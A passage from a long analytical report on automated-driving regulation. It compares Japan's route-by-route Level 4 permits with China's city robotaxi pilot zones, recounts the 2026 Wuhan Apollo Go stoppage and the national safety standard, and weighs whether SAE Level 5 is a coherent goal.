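| 10,000 automated service vehicles by 2030 | Almost all projects still at the trial stage |

The 12 permits cover services in places as far apart as Kamishihoro in Hokkaido and Matsuyama in Ehime, with one in Tokyo's Ota ward and one in Osaka. The total is cumulative, so it may include services that no longer run. It was seven in early 2025, according to 国家公安委員会's *警察における取組について* (2025). Reaching 100 places by March 2028 would take about four new permits a month, but the recent rate has been about one every three months.

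The transport ministry's grants cover four fifths of the initial costs, up to 400 million yen for the leading projects, but a local authority must run its whole route at Level 4 by March 2028 or repay part of the money, according to 国土交通省's *令和８年度 自動運転社会実装推進事業* (2026). This requirement should produce more driverless services, but it also gives towns a good reason to choose an easy route. Even if all 37 projects listed in 国土交通省's *地域公共交通確保維持改善事業費補助金（自動運転社会実装推進事業）の公募結果について* (2026) succeeded, and none already had a permit, the total number of permits would be about 50.

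Many trials use the phrase "Level 4 equivalent". Saga began charging fares on a bus that runs its entire route at this level, with six round trips a day until 22 December 2026, according to バスマガジン's *全区間レベル4相当で初の有償運行！ 佐賀の自動運転バスが社会実装へ前進!!* (2026). The phrase describes the software, so a passenger cannot tell from it whether the city holds a driverless permit. A trip with somebody on board to take the controls is legally ordinary driving.

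### Taxis in Tokyo

Robotaxis will strain the permit system far more than village carts. Waymo has tested in seven Tokyo wards since April 2025 with the ride-hailing firm GO and the taxi company Nihon Kotsu, whose drivers are still on board. The partners aim to start a driverless service in 2027 and eventually run about 100 cars, according to News On Japan's *Japan Aims to Launch First Fully Driverless Taxis in 2027*. Toyota also plans to launch driverless taxis with Waymo in 2027, at a location the companies have yet to choose (News On Japan's *Toyota to Launch Self-Driving Taxis in 2027*). The British company Wayve intended to begin a trial in Tokyo by the end of 2026, as News On Japan's *Tokyo Plans Self-Driving Ride Trial This Year* (2026) reported in September. The Japanese developer Turing told the working group in May that its end-to-end system could drive through Ginza, a crowded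 district of central Tokyo, without human intervention.

On 19 November 2026 the ministry published draft rules for vehicles that cannot exceed 6 km/h without their automated operation device, a category that allows for designs with no driver's seat. Vehicles that carry no passengers would not need seats or seat belts. Japan would adopt a new United Nations regulation on automated driving, and manufacturers would have to document how they manage safety after their vehicles enter service. Most of the rules should take effect on 27 December and the rules for the device on 30 January 2027, according to 日本時事新聞's *運転席の無い自動運転車を想定、保安基準に新区分 国交省が省令案で意見募集* (2026). Operators would still need both approvals.

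### Whether the permits are to blame

The two reviews required for route-by-route approval used to take about 11 months in total, as the transport ministry (国土交通省) acknowledged in *審査に必要な手続の透明性・公平性を確保するための取組* (2024). The ministry promised clearer forms, hands-on support, online site inspections and the reuse of past reviews. Slow reviews delay each service, but they don't limit how many can be reviewed at once. If 50 towns had applied in the same month, all 50 would have had decisions within a year. The shortage of permits therefore probably reflects a shortage of services ready to apply.

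A faster commission would not solve the problems officials found when they interviewed the 13 areas the government selected in March 2026 to lead the way. Many still needed a person to take over at station forecourts, on right turns across traffic, and around parked cars and bicycles. Some routes had weak mobile coverage, and automated services still cost more than ones with drivers.

Traffic law causes some of the difficulty. Tier IV, a Japanese developer, described a junction near the station in Shiojiri where a car turning left must keep to the left edge, then change lanes twice almost at once to turn right into the station. Local drivers turn directly into the second lane. The automated bus obeys the law, which surprises the drivers behind it. The police insist that everyone follow the same rules, but they have answered about 80 questions from developers on how to interpret them. For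 instance, they allow a car to drive over a hatched area to join a long queue for a right turn. The agency said that prefectural forces consult it on doubtful cases so that answers are uniform across prefectures.

The permit rules make it harder for operators to expand. A new route or a change in the number of vehicles needs a fresh review, and a route through two prefectures needs two permits. In March 2026, the lorry developer T2 drove about 500 km between the Tokyo and Osaka regions at Level 2 without manual intervention. To do it at Level 4, the company would need a permit from every prefecture on the way, and the commissions would have to consult every mayor along the route.

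Small domains also produce little evidence. If Eiheiji's three carts each made ten round trips a day all year, they would cover about 44,000 km (27,000 miles). A year without an injury would show, at 95% confidence, only that the injury rate was below about 110 per million miles. Waymo's benchmarks for human drivers range from about 2 to 7. The case for the carts' safety therefore has to rest on their low speed and quiet path, which does little to help a commission judge a bus on a main road. Waymo's larger areas let it build a record that others can check.

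The commission must publish the operator's name, the route, the days and times, the weather limits and the expected effect on traffic, and keep the notice up while the permit lasts. This lets the public know where the vehicles will run, which Tesla's customers in Houston had to guess. If the commission makes it a condition, the operator must also record who was supervising and when, so the police can later find out who was on duty.

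The Kagoshima police note that if a programming error makes a vehicle speed, there may be nobody to punish for the offence, even with a named operator, because nobody may have committed it. The commission can still act against the operator, and prosecutors can charge the operator, the supervisor or the developer with professional negligence if carelessness led to injury or death. This arrangement is reasonable for an honest mistake, but the penalties mostly fall on the operator, which may be a small local company that did not write the software.

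The Tokyo taxis will test whether these protections can work in a larger domain. The notice calls for an identifiable route and suggests drawing it on a map, but does not address a service that could use any of several thousand streets. All seven wards are in one prefecture, so one commission could decide after consulting the seven mayors. If it accepted a map of every permitted street with one set of conditions, Tokyo would have an area-wide permit with a published boundary, much closer to the zones in which Chinese cities admit robotaxis. If it insisted on reviewing each route and each addition to the fleet, the operators would spend much of their time applying for changes. The government could make the delays easier to judge by publishing when each service's vehicle first completed the route without intervention, when the operator applied and when it received the permit.

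## China's robotaxi pilot zones

Chinese cities open a network of roads, sometimes a whole district, to several companies and let each company do more there as it gains experience, whereas a Japanese commission permits one operator's plan for one route. In Wuhan, Baidu's driverless taxi service Apollo Go covered 3,000 km², about 1.7 times the size of Tesla's geofence in Austin, according to *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (金融科技日报, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial-technology news site. On the evening of 31 March 2026, around a hundred of the Wuhan taxis stopped in traffic, and Chinese authorities then froze new robotaxi permits for months.

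### Who decides what

National ministries decide which vehicles manufacturers may make and sell, and cities decide where those vehicles may drive themselves. For tests and trial services, cities write their own rules under a national code from 2021. The coastal city of Xiamen divides the work among three agencies in a draft, 厦门市工业和信息化局's *厦门市智能网联汽车道路测试、示范应用、示范运营实施细则* (2026). The industry bureau coordinates and checks each vehicle against the national ministry's approvals, the transport bureau manages commercial services, and the traffic police issue temporary number plates and deal with crashes.

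Vehicles that manufacturers want to sell have a separate pilot scheme. Under a guide that four ministries issued in November 2023, the manufacturer and an organisation that will use the vehicles run them inside a limited part of one city.

China's traffic law has no chapter on automated driving yet. A draft revision with nine articles on it had its first reading in August 2026. In the meantime, city legislatures have passed their own rules, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). That guide was compiled using language models and warns readers to check the official texts.

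| Place | Local law in force since | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | August 2022, amended in 2026 | Testing, registration, use, data and liability |
| Pudong, a district of Shanghai | February 2023 | Cars with no driver |
| Wuhan | March 2025 | Promotion of the industry, including roadside and cloud equipment |
| Beijing | April 2025 | Infrastructure, road use, safety and liability |
| Chongqing | November 2026 | Testing, commercial services, remote staff, mountain roads |

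Shenzhen has more freedom than most cities because it is a special economic zone, whose legislature may adapt national law within its borders. It can register Level 3 and Level 4 cars from its own product catalogue as well as the national one, but only for use in Shenzhen.

### The ladder of permits

Cities give a company more freedom in steps. In Xiamen's terms, "road testing" checks the driving system, "demonstration application" adds passengers or goods on a trial basis, and "demonstration operation" runs the trips commercially. Cities also decide where the responsible person sits, partly separately from these steps.

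| Step | Person responsible | Roads | Passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road test | Safety officer at the wheel | Designated sections | None from the public |
| Demonstration | Safety officer at the wheel | Designated sections | Trial passengers |
| Commercial demonstration | At first, safety officer at the wheel | Areas the city approves | Customers |
| Empty driver's seat | In some cities, an officer in the front passenger seat and later in the back | Easier areas first | Depends on the permit |
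| Nobody inside | Remote safety officers | Wider areas in stages | Test rides, then customers |

Companies can therefore start charging fares well before they remove the last safety officer from the car. In Guangzhou, a company at the commercial stage begins with a safety officer at the wheel. It may then try driverless services in the city's outer ring, later in the middle ring and finally in the centre, as 翟少辉 (2026) reports in *自动驾驶如何走出“试验田”*, an article in the business magazine Caixin Weekly.

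The steps overlapped for the carmaker XPeng, which had permission to test with an empty driver's seat before it could run a commercial service with an officer at the wheel. According to *XPENG names robotaxi service XPENG YOYO, moves toward public trials* (Wu, 2026), the company built its first production robotaxi in May 2026 and started giving rides to its employees in July. By August it had completed more than 2,000 of these rides and had approval to test with an empty driver's seat on designated roads. In October it invited members of the public, and Guangzhou approved it for commercial demonstration with an officer at the wheel. It expects to try the service without that officer around the end of the year.

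Pingshan, a district of Shenzhen, publishes the mileage it asks for:

| Before a company may... | It generally needs |
|---|---|
| run a paid pilot | 30,000 km of demonstration or paid service anywhere in China, or 10,000 km of automated demonstration in Pingshan |
| use a particular car in that pilot | 240 hours or 1,000 km of demonstration by that car on the proposed routes |
| empty the driver's seat | 15,000 km of testing in Pingshan with that vehicle configuration |
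| demonstrate the service with the seat empty | 8,000 km of driverless testing |
| charge for it with the seat empty | 240 hours or 1,000 km of driverless demonstration by each car |

Up to five matching cars can add their distances together to reach 15,000 km, so each might drive only 3,000 km. Driving the full 15,000 km without an injury crash would show, at 95% confidence, only that the injury-crash rate was below about 320 per million miles, far above the human benchmarks. The thresholds can expose a fault that recurs every few hundred kilometres, such as a junction the car cannot cross, but they are far too low to compare the cars' safety with that of human drivers.

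Under Shanghai's new rules, in force since 30 October 2026, a company that tests or demonstrates with nobody in the car needs one remote safety officer per car, or one for every three cars with approval. If a car breaks down and cannot continue, the company must send people to it within 15 minutes. Each car must keep to the roads, areas and times that officials have confirmed, so its hours are set by its own permit and do not widen automatically at the next step. For ordinary commercial service, the car's model must also be in the national catalogue, and the operator needs the usual transport licences.

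Shanghai's legal minimum ratio of remote staff to cars is public, whereas San Francisco could not get Waymo to disclose how many cars each remote worker handles. A minimum ratio does little, however, when the cars and the staff lose contact.

### Level 3 on named roads

In December 2025 the industry ministry gave conditional approval to two Level 3 cars, both electric saloons, and limited each to particular roads. A Changan model may drive itself in a single lane in congested traffic at up to 50 km/h on expressways in Chongqing, including the city's inner ring. A model from Arcfox, a brand of the Beijing carmaker BAIC, may do so at up to 80 km/h on expressways in Beijing, including the one to Daxing airport. During a ten-second handover to the driver, the Changan would travel at most 139 m and the Arcfox at most 222 m.

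Like the Japanese minister, the Chinese ministry writes the domain into the approval. But the list of roads does not reflect what the car can do, since an expressway in another city could have the same lanes, traffic and markings. The ministry has limited where the cars can cause trouble while it learns about them. That is a sensible reason for a boundary, but a buyer can learn little from the boundary about how capable the system is.

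The approvals use China's own grading scale, GB/T 40429-2021, which took effect on 1 March 2022. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* still listed it as current in late November 2026, and Shenzhen's 2026 registration rules rely on it. In June 2026, *自动驾驶国内新标准即将实施,对比国外标准有何不同?* (天天值得买, 2026), an article on the portal Sina, announced that a new version was about to take effect, but the article reposted an old text that gives the start date as 1 March 2022.

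| Level | SAE name | Chinese name |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Emergency assistance |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Partial driver assistance |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Combined driver assistance |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Conditionally automated driving |
| 4 | High driving automation | Highly automated driving |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Fully automated driving |

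In China's classification, only the names of Levels 3 to 5 include "automated driving", so the scale gives no basis for using the term for a Level 2 car. China's Level 0 also covers only systems that continuously detect some hazards and can warn the driver or intervene briefly, whereas SAE's Level 0 includes cars with no such system.

The difference affects safety at Level 3. If the user ignores a request to take over, the Chinese standard requires the system itself to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Under J3016, a manufacturer may leave out this capability. In 2021 China therefore adopted something close to the amendment that Inagaki and Sheridan wanted SAE to make. The reposted article lists other differences, but some are mistakes. For example, it says that at Level 3 SAE divides detection between the driver and the system, but under J3016 the system does all of it.

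Regulators may soon make the difference between Levels 2 and 3 visible to pedestrians. A draft lighting standard published in October 2026 would allow blue-green lamps only on cars with Level 3 or higher systems. The lamps would switch on and off with the system, and the driver could not operate them.

### The night of 31 March 2026

Wuhan's traffic police began receiving reports of stopped Apollo Go cars at 8:57 pm, according to *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026). Cars stood in the lanes of the city's second and third ring roads, and some were on elevated roads, where passengers could not safely walk off.

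One passenger told a Chinese newspaper that the car moved jerkily, turned a corner and stopped. The screen displayed a message to stay belted in and expect staff in about five minutes. When nobody had come after ten, the passenger pressed the emergency button and reached an agent, who blamed a network fault. The passenger then opened the door and walked away. Another passenger was cut off each time they pressed the button and needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service, as 凤凰网 reports. Spooky puts the longest wait at about 90 minutes. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (数智研究社, 2026) describes a passenger who spent nearly two hours on an elevated road until traffic police helped.

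Some drivers could not avoid the stationary cars and ran into the back of them. The police reported no injuries.

Published counts of the cars differ:

| Source | Number of cars |
|---|---|
| Police notice | Several, with no figure |
| 김현민 (2026), in *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태*, citing Chinese media | Dozens |
| 数智研究社 | About 80 to 100 |
| San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* | About 100 |
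| AI Incident Database's *Entity*, an entry on Baidu | At least 100, "reportedly" |
| Spooky | More than 100 |

Most of these figures fit a total of around 100. The lower ones may come from reporters who counted early in the evening, or only on the main roads that 数智研究社 mentions. None of the accounts cites a count by Baidu or the police, so "more than 100" is plausible but unconfirmed. Baidu must know the number from its own records.

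The cause is less certain than many reports suggest. The police preliminarily found a system fault and said they were still investigating. 数智研究社 states, without citing an official source, that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" that stopped them where they were. The agent's remark about the network is consistent with this, as is an industry source's suggestion, quoted in the Chinese press, that a safety self-check had stopped the cars.

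If that explanation is right, each car may have behaved as its designers intended, and under J3016 a stop in the lane can count as a minimal risk condition. But it would not explain why a car that could still detect the road did not drive to the kerb, or why the link failed for so many cars at once. On 2 April a city transport official promised to publish the findings. In early September Baidu had still not disclosed the trigger or what it had changed, according to 金融科技日报.

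### From the freeze to the restart

Baidu's customer service confirmed on 1 April that the company had suspended Apollo Go throughout Wuhan. Most of the cars then stood under covers in out-of-the-way car parks for four months.

The authorities also stopped granting new permits nationwide. Tessier (2026), in *Robotaxis en Chine*, says the freeze lasted nearly three months and describes an industry-wide safety review involving the industry ministry. Permits returned around 23 July, so by his figure the freeze would have begun in late April, some weeks after the stoppage. The late April date is only approximate, because he also dates the stoppage to April.

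The return was partial. Momenta, a Chinese developer of driving software, was among the first to get a permit, which allowed Level 4 tests in Shenzhen but not a commercial service without a safety driver. Each city still had to carry out its own safety review before approving new trials.

On 3 August 凤凰网 reported that people could again book Apollo Go cars in Wuhan's Economic Development Zone, Caidian and Hanyang districts. Industry analysts described the reopened area as mostly suburban, with simpler roads than the busy centre. Customers in the Economic Development Zone completed trips, but some in Caidian waited a long time without getting a car, so the mapped service area, as in Houston, was larger than the area actually served.

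Restarting in quiet districts means fewer people will be stuck behind the cars if they stop again. But if the cause was in the cloud, another stop is no less likely, because a car in Caidian depends on the same kind of link as one in the centre. To make one less likely, Baidu would have had to change how the cars respond when they lose contact. On 18 August it updated its terms of service to state that the technology was still in testing. Under the terms, customers who book accept the known risks of network faults, lost communications, hacking and power cuts.

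### The national safety standard

China issued its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. News reports date it to August because the industry ministry announced it on the 4th (Xinhua, *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems*, 2026). The standard takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers passenger and goods vehicles, but not automated parking, for which officials are drafting a separate standard. It replaces a voluntary 2024 standard, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*.

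The main requirements, according to the ministry's announcement, 工业和信息化部's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), are:

- The system must drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human driver, and must not create unreasonable risks for its users or other people on the road.
- It must switch on and off safely, show its state clearly, and carry out a minimal risk strategy when the standard calls for one.
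- A Level 3 car must monitor whether the driver is able to take over.
- The manufacturer must tell buyers the car's level, abilities, limits and the user's changing role.
- Inspectors check the company's safety management and its safety file. Independent laboratories then run simulation, track and road tests.

J3016 has no equivalent of the first requirement because its levels do not measure performance. The driver monitoring covers something that SAE leaves to manufacturers.

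The safety file is a safety case, like the one Waymo keeps. 潘少颖 (2026) explains in *自动驾驶“强标”获批！跑一亿公里也不算数？* that a company must support each claim in the file with test data that others can reproduce, and must update the file when it adds an operating area, enlarges its fleet or changes the software. The company must therefore justify its operating domain with evidence, and revisit that evidence each time it expands the domain. A representative of the robotaxi company Pony.ai said that the industry has plenty of road data but lacks the methods to turn it into this kind of evidence.

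A separate recommended standard, GB/T 45312-2025, sets out how engineers should describe the limits. It uses the term "design operating condition", which covers the operational design domain plus the state of the vehicle, the driver and the passengers. A Level 3 car whose user has fallen asleep could therefore be outside its operating conditions even on a dry, permitted road at a permitted speed. Including the user's state is useful because the system can rely on a human fallback only if that person is awake.

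The draft traffic law would give these limits legal force. Manufacturers would have to prevent anyone from activating the system outside its design operating conditions, and advertising could not contradict those conditions. If an engaged system broke a traffic rule, the manufacturer or importer would be held responsible unless it could prove that the system was not involved. In Japan, by contrast, most of the penalties fall on the operator.

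The standard could also prevent a repeat of Wuhan, depending on its final wording. The draft that officials completed in June required a car to respond reasonably with its own equipment when communications became unstable or remote help failed. TechNode lists remote assistance among the subjects of the final text. The draft's requirement would solve much of the problem if cars met it by driving to the kerb, but not if they met it by stopping in their lanes. The tests the ministry describes examine a system's driving, and its announcement mentions no test in which a whole fleet loses its link at once. A city could run such a test by disconnecting 50 cars on a closed site and counting how many were still blocking a lane ten minutes later.

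Shanghai requires a company to suspend its activities when a car's data feed to the city's monitoring platform breaks. If the company's software responds by halting every affected car on the spot, an outage on the city's side could stop the fleet unless officials apply the rule carefully. The rule would be safer if it let cars finish the trip or reach a parking place first.

### For and against zones

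A pilot zone lets a company drive enough to learn from the experience. By mid-2026, Apollo Go had driven more than 240 million km across all its cities with nobody in the car. Because several companies use the same streets, a city can also compare them under similar conditions.

Cities can also withdraw permission quickly. Apollo Go stopped taking bookings in Wuhan within a day, and its service resumed four months later in only three districts. In Zhuzhou, a smaller city, the ride company Hello began a robotaxi trial in August 2025. It suspended the service after one of its cars ran over pedestrians in December, and city staff could give no date for its return. Withdrawing a permit does not help people already hurt or stranded, but it limits how long faulty cars stay on the road.

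However, some faults can affect cars in more than one city. Wuhan's suspension applied only to Wuhan, and Baidu has not said whether its cars in Beijing or Shenzhen depended on the same cloud systems. If they did, those cities still faced the same risk. The national freeze did not address this either, because it stopped new permits, including those for companies whose cars had not failed, but left existing ones in place.

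The rules also vary from place to place. Shanghai requires companies to report a serious crash within 24 hours, while Pingshan requires a report within 12 hours, or one hour if the outcome is especially severe. Pingshan's scheme for small driverless vehicles includes street sweepers, but the scheme in Longgang, another district of the same city, excludes them. Some variation is reasonable, since a district with many schools may want stricter limits than an industrial one. The reason for varying the deadline for reporting an injury is less clear.

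Little of what the cities learn reaches the public. Companies testing in Shanghai report to officials twice a year, and those running demonstrations report quarterly. A national platform for safety incidents is still being drafted. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court said that courts may order companies to hand over driving records needed to find the cause of a crash. These measures help officials and litigants, but not a city that wants to know what happened in Wuhan before it admits the same operator. California's rules have many gaps, but Waymo had to count its stoppages after the San Francisco power cut, and the count is public.

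Permits carry over only partly between cities. Beijing and Shenzhen recognise some test results from elsewhere, and Pingshan accepts mileage from anywhere in China for a first paid pilot. But to operate there with no one in the driver's seat, a company needs 15,000 km in Pingshan, regardless of its driverless mileage in Wuhan or Guangzhou. Local mileage can reveal unusual junctions or local habits, but it is a slow way to recheck the brakes, the backup computer or the response to a lost link, which are the same in every city.

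The national standard could separate these questions. Pony.ai expects to use the same evidence in many cities. Others in the industry expect far fewer repeat checks, and expect smaller companies to drop out because they cannot afford the safety file. From July 2027 a district such as Pingshan could accept the national tests for the vehicle and keep its own trial for streets, stopping places and emergency response. If it still requires the same 15,000 km from every new arrival, companies will have to meet the national requirements on top of the local ones.

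Shanghai plans to open 2,000 km² and more than 5,000 km of roads to automated vehicles by 2027, according to 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海高级别自动驾驶引领区“模速智行”行动计划* (2026). If it published each district's stoppages and remote interventions as the district opened, other cities would have a reason to trust its results.

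## Whether Level 5 is a coherent goal

Every driverless service in China, Japan and the United States runs inside a boundary that a company or an authority has drawn. A Level 5 system would need no such boundary. Engineers disagree about whether the idea is coherent, whether anyone can build such a system and whether it would be worth the cost. They often argue about all three at once, though the goal could be coherent and still be unachievable or too expensive.

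### What SAE International requires

SAE International requires "sustained and unconditional" performance at Level 5, but "unconditional" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. The system has to drive only where, and in whatever road conditions, a typically skilled human reasonably could, and only within its region of the world. Inside those limits, its designers may not restrict it by weather, time of day or place. SAE then adds some qualifications:

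- The car may pull over and wait when conditions would defeat a human driver too, such as a white-out, a flooded road or glare ice.
- A company may keep the car inside one country for legal or business reasons. A system that can drive on every American road is still Level 5 if the law keeps it out of Canada.
- A road that the system cannot drive does not automatically reduce it to Level 4, because the level depends on design intent.

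Level 5 therefore does have a limit, which SAE sets by comparison with people instead of in lux or millimetres of rain.

The exception for business reasons is harder to apply. SAE also accepts that a Level 4 domain may reflect business choices, so two companies' systems could have the same geofence but different levels. SAE's only example of the exception is a whole country. If the exception applies at any scale, a company could confine its taxis to one city, say it did so only for profit, and call them Level 5. Outsiders could test that claim by asking to take a few of the cars to another state.

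### The limits of every machine

CleanTechnica's *True Level 5 Autonomy Isn’t Possible, & Nobody Really Even Wants That* (2021) argues that a vehicle with no limits might be impossible because software makes errors in situations that its training data hardly covered, for example by mistaking the moon for a yellow traffic light. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said on 13 November 2018 that "autonomy always will have some constraints", according to The Auto Channel's *Autonomous cars won't ever be able to drive in all conditions* (2018). In an interview that CNN (2018) published eight days later, he called Level 5 "a somewhat unreasonable expectation" and said it was hardly necessary because people so rarely drive from San Francisco to Santiago, Chile.

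All machines have limits, and SAE's definition of Level 5 allows for them. Krafcik's example, a drive from San Francisco to Santiago, is impossible for a human too, because no road crosses the Darién Gap, a stretch of jungle and swamp between Panama and Colombia. Level 5 is often misunderstood as having no limits. CNN described it as going anywhere at any time in any weather, and *Teaching Cars to Drive* (2025), an overview of automated vehicles, describes it in much the same way. The objection that all machines have limits rules out Level 5 in that sense, but under SAE's definition it shows only that the car must sometimes stop, as people do.

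*Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026), a paper on how much authority software should have to revise itself, uses driving automation as its model and raises a better objection. It treats the domain as an envelope that humans own. The machine has full authority to drive inside the envelope and none outside it, and this condition makes the definition usable.

A Level 5 car has no written domain, so it has to judge for itself whether a person could manage the road ahead. An inspector with a rain gauge can show that a Level 4 car broke a limit of 2.5 mm of rain an hour, but if a Level 5 car drives into a ford, the inspector can offer only an opinion about what a typical driver would have done. People would keep some authority over the car by choosing its destination, but they would lose a limit that they can check.

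### What a typical driver can do

SAE does not say how to measure "typically skilled" or "reasonably". Its list of conditions that a driver might not manage includes glare ice, yet people in northern Finland drive on icy roads all winter with studded tyres. The words "region of the world" would help if SAE said how large a region is. Its example is the United States, which includes both Florida and Alaska.

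A regulator could use traffic counts to define when driving is reasonable, for example by ruling that it is reasonable whenever a road carries at least half its usual traffic. Suppose a mountain road carries 1,000 cars on a normal January weekday, 700 in light snow and 30 in a blizzard. A Level 5 car would then have to drive in the light snow but could wait out the blizzard. The threshold is arbitrary, and some people stay at home in snow for other reasons, such as a closed school. But if a regulator can replace a vague term with a number, the vagueness is a drafting problem, and the idea behind the term can still be coherent.

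Defenders of Level 5 can also point to the driving licence. A learner's test typically involves less than an hour of driving on local roads in that day's weather, but a learner who passes may then drive at night, in snow and often abroad. The examiner's standard is about as loose as SAE's, yet people still treat the licence as meaningful. Fortune's *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver's test* (2024) reports that Henry Liu of the University of Michigan has proposed a similar test for self-driving cars.

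The comparison shows that a loose standard can work for people, but not that a short test would work for software. A new driver has years of experience of snow, darkness and other people's behaviour before the test, and insurers have long records of how new drivers perform afterwards. If a system passes a test in June, the result is no evidence of how it will drive in January. Some places also bar new drivers from driving late at night, so even a human licence can have a restricted domain.

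### Claims that failures cannot refute

Because a system's level depends on what its maker designed it to do, the maker could answer every failure by saying that it had meant the system to cope. A claim of Level 5 would then seem impossible to disprove.

A Level 5 claim can be disproved from the maker's own records. If the engineers programmed the car to refuse gravel roads, or decided never to prepare it for snow, it has a limited domain and is not Level 5, even if it has never failed in public. A pattern of failures can also be evidence that a limit is intended. A single failure on a washed-out track may be a defect. But if the car has struggled on gravel for two years and the maker has responded by blocking all gravel roads, the block is hard to see as anything but a design limit. SAE does not state how many such failures would rule out Level 5, so a regulator has to decide.

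This difficulty exists at every level, but it is greater at Level 5 because the claim covers every road. If performance determined a system's level, failure on a single steep hill could disprove a Level 5 claim, and no manufacturer could sustain one. Assigning levels by design intent avoids this but makes the claim harder for outsiders to test.

### Testing every road

If a car completes 298 randomly chosen road sections without a failure, driving each once, a regulator can be 95% confident that it handles at least 99% of all sections. Raising that share to 99.99% takes about 30,000 sections, and no number of runs can establish 100%. Repeating the larger test in ten kinds of weather and light would take about 300,000 runs and would still miss any conditions that nobody thought to list, a problem that writers of Level 4 domains also face.

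This would make Level 5 an unworkable goal if it required perfection. But SAE compares the system with people, so a fair test would also send licensed drivers over the same sections and count their failures. Large Level 4 domains have a similar problem, since nobody has driven every street in Waymo's 18 Californian counties in every kind of fog. However, a Level 4 operator can remove a road that proves too difficult, while a Level 5 maker that does this for technical reasons is moving back to Level 4.

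Smith (2026), in *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*, told US senators that directly establishing a system's safety takes "literally millions of miles". Regulators therefore need a way to predict safety, and he thinks the best proxy is whether the company is trustworthy. A Level 5 claim would depend on that proxy more than any other claim would, because the system would have no driving record on so many of the roads.

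Smith also wants safety cases to cover regional power and phone failures, large earthquakes and mass evacuations. A Level 4 operator can take its cars off the road beforehand, as Waymo did before the November storms in San Francisco. People drive in evacuations, so a Level 5 car would have to as well. SAE allows remote assistants at Level 5, but the car could not depend on them for ordinary driving, since a typical driver can drive without a phone signal.

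### Forecasts of unrestricted driving

The boldest forecasts have come from Elon Musk:

| Date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Autonomous cars within three years | Tesla missed the deadline |
| 2019 | Driverless robotaxis in 2020 | Rides with no safety operator began in early 2026 |
| July 2025 | Driverless ride-hailing for probably half the US population by the end of the year | Tesla fell far short |
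| January 2026 | Approval of the supervised software in Europe and China in February | Dutch approval came in April, and Musk was still hoping for Chinese approval in December |
| December 2026 | Unsupervised driving everywhere on Earth in 2027 | Not yet due |

The first two are in Reuters' *Elon Musk’s late and unfulfilled Tesla promises* (2025) and AP News' *Would you hail a 'robotaxi'?* (2025). CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk’s Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* (2026) quotes the third, and the Chinese business news site 每经网 reports the fourth in *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (2026). The record is a good reason to discount Musk's dates, but it is weaker evidence about the eventual outcome, because Tesla did remove the safety operators, though more than five years late.

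Musk made the latest forecast at Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, where he said he was 99% confident that the company's unsupervised self-driving would work everywhere (Ehsan, 2026, *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*). Software that did this would meet SAE's definition of Level 5 or come very close. But the forecast is Musk's own and not company guidance, and each country will make its own decision about driverless cars. Musk also told the meeting that Tesla had "to be careful about the expansion" of its driverless service.

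Musk could therefore be right about the software and wrong about when customers may use it. Hudson Labs (2026) has compiled 151 of his public predictions about Tesla since 2019 and checked whether each came true by its deadline. To score this one, someone will have to decide what "work" means. Tesla could settle the technical part by letting an outside body choose roads at random in ten countries and send cars along them, with a safety driver who intervenes only to prevent a crash.

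No manufacturer appears to claim that it has a Level 5 system. Waymo's cars are Level 4. Tesla does not classify its software by SAE level, according to *List of predictions for autonomous Tesla vehicles by Elon Musk*, although it told California's regulator that the software was Level 2.

Researchers mostly expect Level 5 to take a long time. *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2025), a simulator study, calls Level 5 vehicles "a distant reality". *Teaching Cars to Drive* mentions studies that put full automation no earlier than 2060, and names the unpredictability of human drivers as one of the main barriers. That barrier is probably lower than the paper suggests, because Waymo's cars already share crowded streets with human drivers and have fewer injury crashes than those drivers do.

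Others doubt that Level 5 will ever arrive. In a panel discussion for The Wall Street Journal, Raj Rajkumar said that it "may in fact never be possible", or was at least many years or decades away. Another panellist, Reers, said that it would require human-level artificial intelligence, and that there was no accepted theory of how to build it. Driverless taxis already work across large areas without such a theory, so if Reers is right, human-level intelligence is needed only for the roads and situations that remain.

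The engineering professor Missy Cummings told the podcast The Deep View that cars have trouble forming a correct picture of the world, and that companies are "never going to solve it". She may be right, but people misperceive things too. A Level 5 system would need to make few enough of these errors, and Waymo's record suggests that a company can do that inside an operational design domain.

In January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted that no driverless taxi service would operate on all the streets of Cambridgeport in Massachusetts and Greenwich Village in New York before 2035. Both districts are small and crowded, so he expects even a tiny part of what Level 5 requires to take until at least 2035. He also predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028.

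Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* in mid-2026 that the 50-city prediction was safe. He expected Waymo to reach ten major cities that year and could not see it growing fivefold in the next. Waymo has since reached 14, so it would have to grow about three and a half times in 2027, still a lot for one year. Brooks (2026) also wrote, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service". That view has held up less well, since Tesla was running driverless cars in eight cities by December.

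Even hopeful researchers tend to aim lower than Musk. The head of NVIDIA's autonomous vehicle research writes in *The Path to Level 4 Autonomy* that artificial intelligence has transformed nearly every component of these systems, but the goal it describes as within reach is Level 4. Taskin Padir, who studies autonomous vehicles at Northeastern University, thinks they are a net good and can outperform people in many ways, but he told the university's *Navigating the Risks of Self Driving Tech* that they do not yet handle every scenario.

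### Whether the last roads are worth the cost

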